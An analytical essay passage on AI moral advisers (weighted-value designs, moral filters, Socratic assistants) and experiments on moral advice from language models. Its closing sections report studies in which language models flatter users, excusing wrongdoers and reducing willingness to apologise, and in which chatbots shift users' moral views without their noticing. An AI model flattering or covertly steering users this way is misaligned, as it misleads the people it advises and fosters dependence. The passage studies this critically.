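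The harm from a false alarm depends on how the user responds. If he tries to correct for a bias he doesn't have, he spoils a sound judgment. If he waits until the morning, he loses a few hours and reaches the same conclusion. Waiting also doesn't require anyone to know which way tiredness pushes him, and the evidence on that is poor. The chapter's warning would be safer without its diagnosis. The software could notify the user that he has slept four hours and that the letter can wait, without mentioning utility.

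A nurse or police officer on a night shift often can't put off a decision. For such people, it may be better to change their condition than to correct their judgment. Sunde and colleagues ran their night shifts under either warm white or bluer light. The score for principled reasoning was clearly lower under warm white light than in the daytime (44 against 51). Under bluer light it was 48, which did not differ significantly from the daytime score. The scores under the two lights did not differ significantly from each other either, so the result is only a reason for further research. If further research confirmed the effect, an employer could improve the night staff's judgment by changing the bulbs, without monitoring anyone.

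The least certain part of the proposal is whether people correct themselves when warned. The experiments on hormones and sleep altered people's condition and measured the effect, but they did not test what happens when people are told that their judgment may be off. Watches already prompt their owners to stand up or go to bed, but the owners only have to follow the prompt. People who learn that they may be overvaluing utility have to work out how far to revise their opinion while still in the condition that prompted the warning.

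### Prompts for people who already care

Klincewicz has a different objection to the gender prompt. He argues that it is useless to a user who has overcome his bias or doesn't count overcoming it among his values. A user who does care about overcoming it should already have thought of the matter himself, so it is unclear what the software adds.

This leaves out people who care about something but fail to think of it at the time, as most people do when they are busy. O'Neill and colleagues, including Klincewicz himself, later described such a case. Flora cares about animals and is visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken for her. The assistant reminds Flora to consider how her grandmother will feel if she refuses it, because on earlier visits Flora regretted having overlooked the cook's feelings. Flora already believes that those feelings matter, so she only needs to be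 reminded of them before she answers.

The gender prompt could work in the same way for a manager who believes in equal treatment but has to read forty applications quickly. It is easier to act on than the warning about testosterone, because he can have a colleague cover the names without knowing whether he favours men or women, or by how much. It would not help someone like Klincewicz's imaginary John, who is prejudiced and thinks his prejudice is justified.

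The qualification "where possible" is important because the manager can't make himself gender-blind in an interview. Some questions of fairness also require him to look at gender, such as whether the women on his team earn less than the men for the same work. If the software gave the prompt for every decision about fairness, it would prompt him in these cases to ignore the fact he ought to check. It has to recognise what kind of fairness is at stake, which takes much more understanding than giving a reminder.

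### Privacy

A system that monitors sleep, hormones, drugs and surroundings all day would collect a great deal of information about its user and anyone near him. O'Neill and colleagues warn that someone could repurpose the moral data in such systems for blackmail or to expose political dissidents. They also point out that patterns found among users would let others predict the moral views of people who have never used an assistant. The record of warnings would also be sensitive. If a surgeon operated after the software had warned her that she was too tired, a patient's lawyer would want to see that entry. A jury might not know that, with the error rates in the example above, about seven in ten such entries would be false alarms.

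## Judging whether the user has become more moral

Someone who has used the moral AI for a year could judge whether it has worked by asking whether he now acts more consistently with his own values, acts better by a standard other people share, or reasons better when the device is off. These questions can have different answers. A man who gives to charity whenever his phone prompts him does well by most people's standards, but he may not know why he is giving, and he may stop if he loses the phone.

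The 2015 design aims at consistency with the user's own values. His weights determine the advice, and the warnings about sleep and hormones should bring him back to his enduring principles. This fits a definition by Persson and Savulescu, quoted by Landes and colleagues, in which a moral enhancer strengthens a person's disposition to try to do what he thinks he ought to do. It fits less well with Persson and Savulescu's reasons for wanting moral enhancement. Climate change and engineered viruses become less dangerous only if people act better by some shared standard, and consistency helps with that only when their values are already good enough.

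Even consistency is hard to measure. If the user followed 12 of the software's 20 recommendations in his first month and 17 of 20 in his twelfth, he may have become more consistent, or the software may have adjusted his weights to fit what he was already doing. Researchers could judge him by the weights he entered at the start, but they would then count a sincere change of mind as a failure. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge a related difficulty, that the user judges the advice by the same criteria that produced it. They think an external device is easier to examine than one's own character, but they concede that this does not solve the problem. They also rely on surprising advice to make the user question his criteria.

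### John and the police officer

Klincewicz thinks consistency is too low a standard. He imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John should at least report the officer, but he does nothing, because racist parents, friends and neighbours taught him to despise Chinese people. Klincewicz then imagines John in the same situation with the moral AI.

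If the prejudice is unconscious, the extra information might change what John does. Klincewicz thinks John more likely knows his reasons. In that case, when the environment monitor tells him that the victim is Chinese and that this is morally relevant, it only confirms his view that he needn't bother. When the prompter alerts him that an officer is breaking the law, he explains the offence away. Klincewicz compares him to the lynch mob in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, which went ahead even though police officers had told it that lynching was illegal.

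Klincewicz supposes that John gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the software correctly recommends reporting the officer. John ignores the recommendation because he believes that Chinese people differ in some way that justifies treating them differently. If the software changes his weights because he failed to act, he protests because he believes he cares a great deal about justice and benevolence.

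John's weights show how much he cares about justice but not whom he thinks it covers, which is where his fault lies. The chapter's list has no place to enter that, so the software has to make its own assumption when it scores the options. If it recommends reporting the abuse, it has counted the victim as fully as anyone else, which John does not do. The advice is therefore right by a shared standard but arguably wrong by John's, since an adviser strictly faithful to him would score the abuse close to 0 and tell him to walk on.

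Klincewicz overstates his case when he expects people with the moral AI to go on doing whatever they were doing before. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, grant that users with the wrong values may become more consistently wrong, but they point out that clarity and knowledge can still help anyone who is not wholly on the wrong path. That includes the manager who believes in equal treatment and has forty applications to read, but not John, whom Klincewicz designed to be someone the software could not help.

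### Objective standards and moral filters

Savulescu and Maslen respond to cases like John's by distinguishing pluralism from relativism. They hold that common morality requires "some objective standards" (p. 91), so not every value is acceptable. Their list of nine values helps a little, since it leaves out revenge and racial purity. But the list is only a starting point, and a gangster could weight family and promises at 1 and everything else at 0 without choosing a disreputable value.

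Giubilini and Savulescu would have a pool of moral experts build "moral filters" into the artificial moral advisor to limit the criteria that users can enter. For example, the advisor might never advise killing or stealing. They defend the filters on practical grounds, arguing that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life, even on people who disagree, without first settling whether morality is objective. They admit that stealing is sometimes permissible, as when it saves someone from starvation. But they consider such cases rare, and think the filter does no harm if users know they must decide these cases for themselves.

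Somebody has to choose the experts, and the experts have to agree. Even a filter against killing becomes controversial when a user asks about abortion, assisted dying or slaughtering a pig. The Catholic advisor and the utilitarian one, both of which Giubilini and Savulescu want to allow, would disagree about which of these are wrong. So the disagreement that tailoring was meant to avoid returns in a milder form, because the experts need to agree only on a minimum, not on a whole moral theory.

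A minimum standard that nearly everyone accepts would not affect John, because he has no wish to kill or rob anybody. To address his case, the designers would have to make the software count everyone equally, and then decide when users may still favour their own families. Even that would not help much, because a filter can only block bad advice, and John doesn't need any advice to do nothing.

Berber adds that forbidding certain values restricts the autonomy that the design was supposed to protect. Volkman and Gabriels see a dilemma for every adviser of this kind. If it only serves the user's existing values, it can improve him only a little. If it pushes him towards a moral view he doesn't share, he must either obey it or carry on as he was.

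### A system that argues

Klincewicz would rather give John arguments. His alternative system would answer a question such as "should I report this to the authorities?" with yes or no and then give reasons. It would start from premises that are hard to dispute and draw on Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice, perhaps choosing whichever is closest to John's outlook. Klincewicz expects John to resist, but John would now know that his prejudice conflicts with theories he can't easily dismiss. He would have to accept the argument, reject it openly or live with the contradiction.

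Because such a system favors some moral views over others, it is open to the objection that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone against his will for his own good. Klincewicz takes this objection seriously. Following the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, he contrasts a seat-belt law, which doesn't interfere with anything that matters to a driver, with a ban on mountaineering, which may take away part of a climber's idea of who he is. Beliefs can also be central to a person's idea of who he is, and John's racist beliefs may be central to his.

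He replies that persuasion, unlike coercion, leaves a person with a say in who he becomes. He concedes that persuasion can turn into manipulation, for instance when the speaker overwhelms the listener with information or leaves out important evidence. Even honest argument can be disrespectful if it expresses a low opinion of the listener or gives him no chance to think for himself. Klincewicz believes his system avoids these faults because a machine has no opinion of John and its arguments give him a chance to deliberate. John would also have chosen to use it.

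The reply would be stronger if Klincewicz relied on the arguments alone, but he also hopes to exploit people's sometimes undeserved trust in automated systems, so that John accepts from a machine what he would reject from a person. If John changes his mind because he trusts the machine, the argument hasn't persuaded him. It is also doubtful that people have this extra trust. In *A moral Turing test*, people often could not tell whether a human or a language model had written a moral justification, and they agreed more with the ones they believed were human, regardless of who had written them.

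Richter objects that Klincewicz assumes moral behaviour is easy to tell from immoral behaviour, even though people mostly turn to ethics when the answer is unclear. John's case is hard for the 2015 design, but the designers of a system that argues with its users would find it easy because they know in advance what the system should conclude. If a daughter were deciding whether to move her father into a care home, the designers would have to choose which moral theory the system argues from, and that choice might determine the answer.

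### Deference and the Socratic assistant

A user can improve by his own standards and by other people's without learning anything. Savulescu and Maslen concede that the moral AI might encourage deference instead of "deeper reflection" (p. 92). Deference means accepting advice because of who or what gives it, without weighing the reasons for it.

Landes and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which Rahij can either tell Sonja that it is raining or point at the window so that she sees for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but if he tells her, her knowledge depends on him. This hardly matters for rain, but it matters in ethics because someone who has merely accepted that an act is wrong can't work out whether a slightly different act is wrong too. Landes and colleagues compare users of the 2015 design to drivers with satellite navigation, who reach their destination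 but don't learn the way as well as drivers without it, so a user whose device fails is no better than before.

Tailoring the software to a user's own values may make deference worse. Landes and colleagues suggest that people who have entered their values may feel that their moral work is finished, and people already tend to think their values are better than other people's. A user might therefore see no danger in obeying software that applies his own moral code, even if he would hesitate to obey software that applied a stranger's.

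Defenders of the Socratic assistant, including Lara, similarly object that the user of the 2015 design is too passive, because after choosing his weights he only has to accept or reject the result and need not understand how it follows from his values. Their assistant starts without a list of values. The user proposes a solution, and the assistant asks for his reasons, what he means by his terms, whether his facts are right and whether his claims contradict each other. It can also warn him that he is tired. The user gives the final answer, and he should need less help over time.

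This method suits John's case better than weights do. An assistant that asked him what he meant by justice, and whether it applied to the person in front of him, would bring out the belief that the list of values leaves out. He might still give a bad answer, but he would have to state it. The obvious weakness is that a user who doesn't want to think about the question can end the conversation.

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that an adviser can also provoke reflection when its advice surprises the user. They describe this as a move towards reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. In their example, a utilitarian altruist settles on giving a third of his income. But he may have thought hard about what he owes, or he may only have found a figure he could afford. The adviser can't distinguish these cases, but a Socratic assistant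 would at least ask him why a third was enough.

Volkman and Gabriels agree with the Socratic approach but find the proposed assistant too neutral. The real Socrates had a point of view, and people have made moral progress by arguing with others who had their own. They propose several AI mentors, such as a Stoic, a Confucian and a follower of Rawls, who would debate with the user and with one another. They would judge the user as a teacher judges a philosophy student, by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of his contributions. This is a usable measure of reasoning, but a clever student can do well on it and still treat people badly. Landes and colleagues also favour the Socratic design, provided the user thinks its questions are worth his effort and doesn't treat it as an authority.

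Berber assesses the designs by their effectiveness, their respect for autonomy and their effect on people's natural moral skills. The 2015 design respects autonomy well, but it is effective only if the user already has good values. It could improve or weaken the user's moral skills, since seeing what one's values imply in practice is part of understanding them. The Socratic designs do well on autonomy and skills, but Berber thinks they amount to advanced moral education, which is slow and takes more persistence than many people have. Savulescu and others sought alternatives to moral education because it was slow.

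### Experiments on moral advice from language models

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated its influence on them. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed up with two studies of 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. People who feared being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI, which looks more like deference than persuasion by good reasons.

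An adviser that contradicts itself can't make its user more consistent, and newer models still sometimes contradict themselves. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same but varied how the story was told and how the model had to answer. Changing either could change the verdict, including whether the model blamed or excused the person telling the story. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes an advisor built from several language models, notes that a model can also judge the same dilemma differently when asked twice. Fixed weights and scores would avoid this, which favours the 2015 arithmetic, but only if the software describes the options the same way each time.

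The closest thing to a trial of Klincewicz's arguing system is an experiment by Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one arguing from deontology (the view that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences) and the other from utilitarianism. 124 people first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, exchanging about 49 messages each on average. Two weeks later they judged the dilemmas alone again. The harmful act did more good than harm in only half the dilemmas, so the researchers could measure people's reluctance to do harm separately from their concern for the best outcome.

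Each chatbot moved people towards the moral theory it argued for. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, without the chatbots, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Klincewicz is therefore right that a machine can argue people into a different moral outlook. But a machine could do this in either direction, so changing people's outlook is not evidence that it has made them more moral.

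In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them without one, and then rated 11 proposed policies. Lyu and colleagues found that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's deontological leaning, made them less willing to vote for each policy, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. Few people on the left or the right would call that pattern an improvement. The researchers attribute it to a reluctance to endorse any change that might do wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect through people's utilitarian leaning.

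These results are only partial evidence of how people reason without the device. People kept their new leanings when they judged alone, but the follow-up used dilemmas they had already discussed, so they could have remembered their conclusions. The policies were new to them, but the researchers recorded only their opinions, not the quality of their reasons.

Other studies differ on how long such changes last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the 53 participants' ratings had shifted by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations straight after the conversations, and by 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot produced no shift. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, though their views on punishment did not change. By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that advice from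 a robot shifted choices about as much as advice from a human, but that people often drifted back towards their original preferences when they heard other advice. The results may differ because a soldier who hears one recommendation has less to remember than someone who has argued through 20 dilemmas. Most users of a moral AI would also keep hearing other advice from friends, newspapers and colleagues.

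The best evidence on conduct judged by a shared standard concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

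Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

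Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The experiment also had no group without an adviser, so part of the difference between the flattering and franker models may be good done by the franker one, which would be encouraging for the Socratic assistant. The result is more worrying for an adviser that takes its standards from the user. If the user is also its only source of information about a quarrel, he may describe the other person unfairly, and the adviser may then tell him that he was right by his own standards. Richter argues that critical judgment needs the kind of resistance a good friend or teacher provides, but people in these experiments preferred the model that offered less of it.

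None of these experiments tests the 2015 design, because no participant entered weights and received advice calculated from them. A fair trial would randomly assign people to use that adviser, a Socratic assistant or nothing for several months. Researchers could compare each person's conduct with the values that person stated at the start, and ask colleagues who didn't know the person's group how he or she had treated them. They could then take the tools away and give everyone unfamiliar problems, marking the reasons as well as the answers. They should not rely on users' own judgment of whether the adviser helped, because the people who talked to the flattering model would probably have said it helped them.
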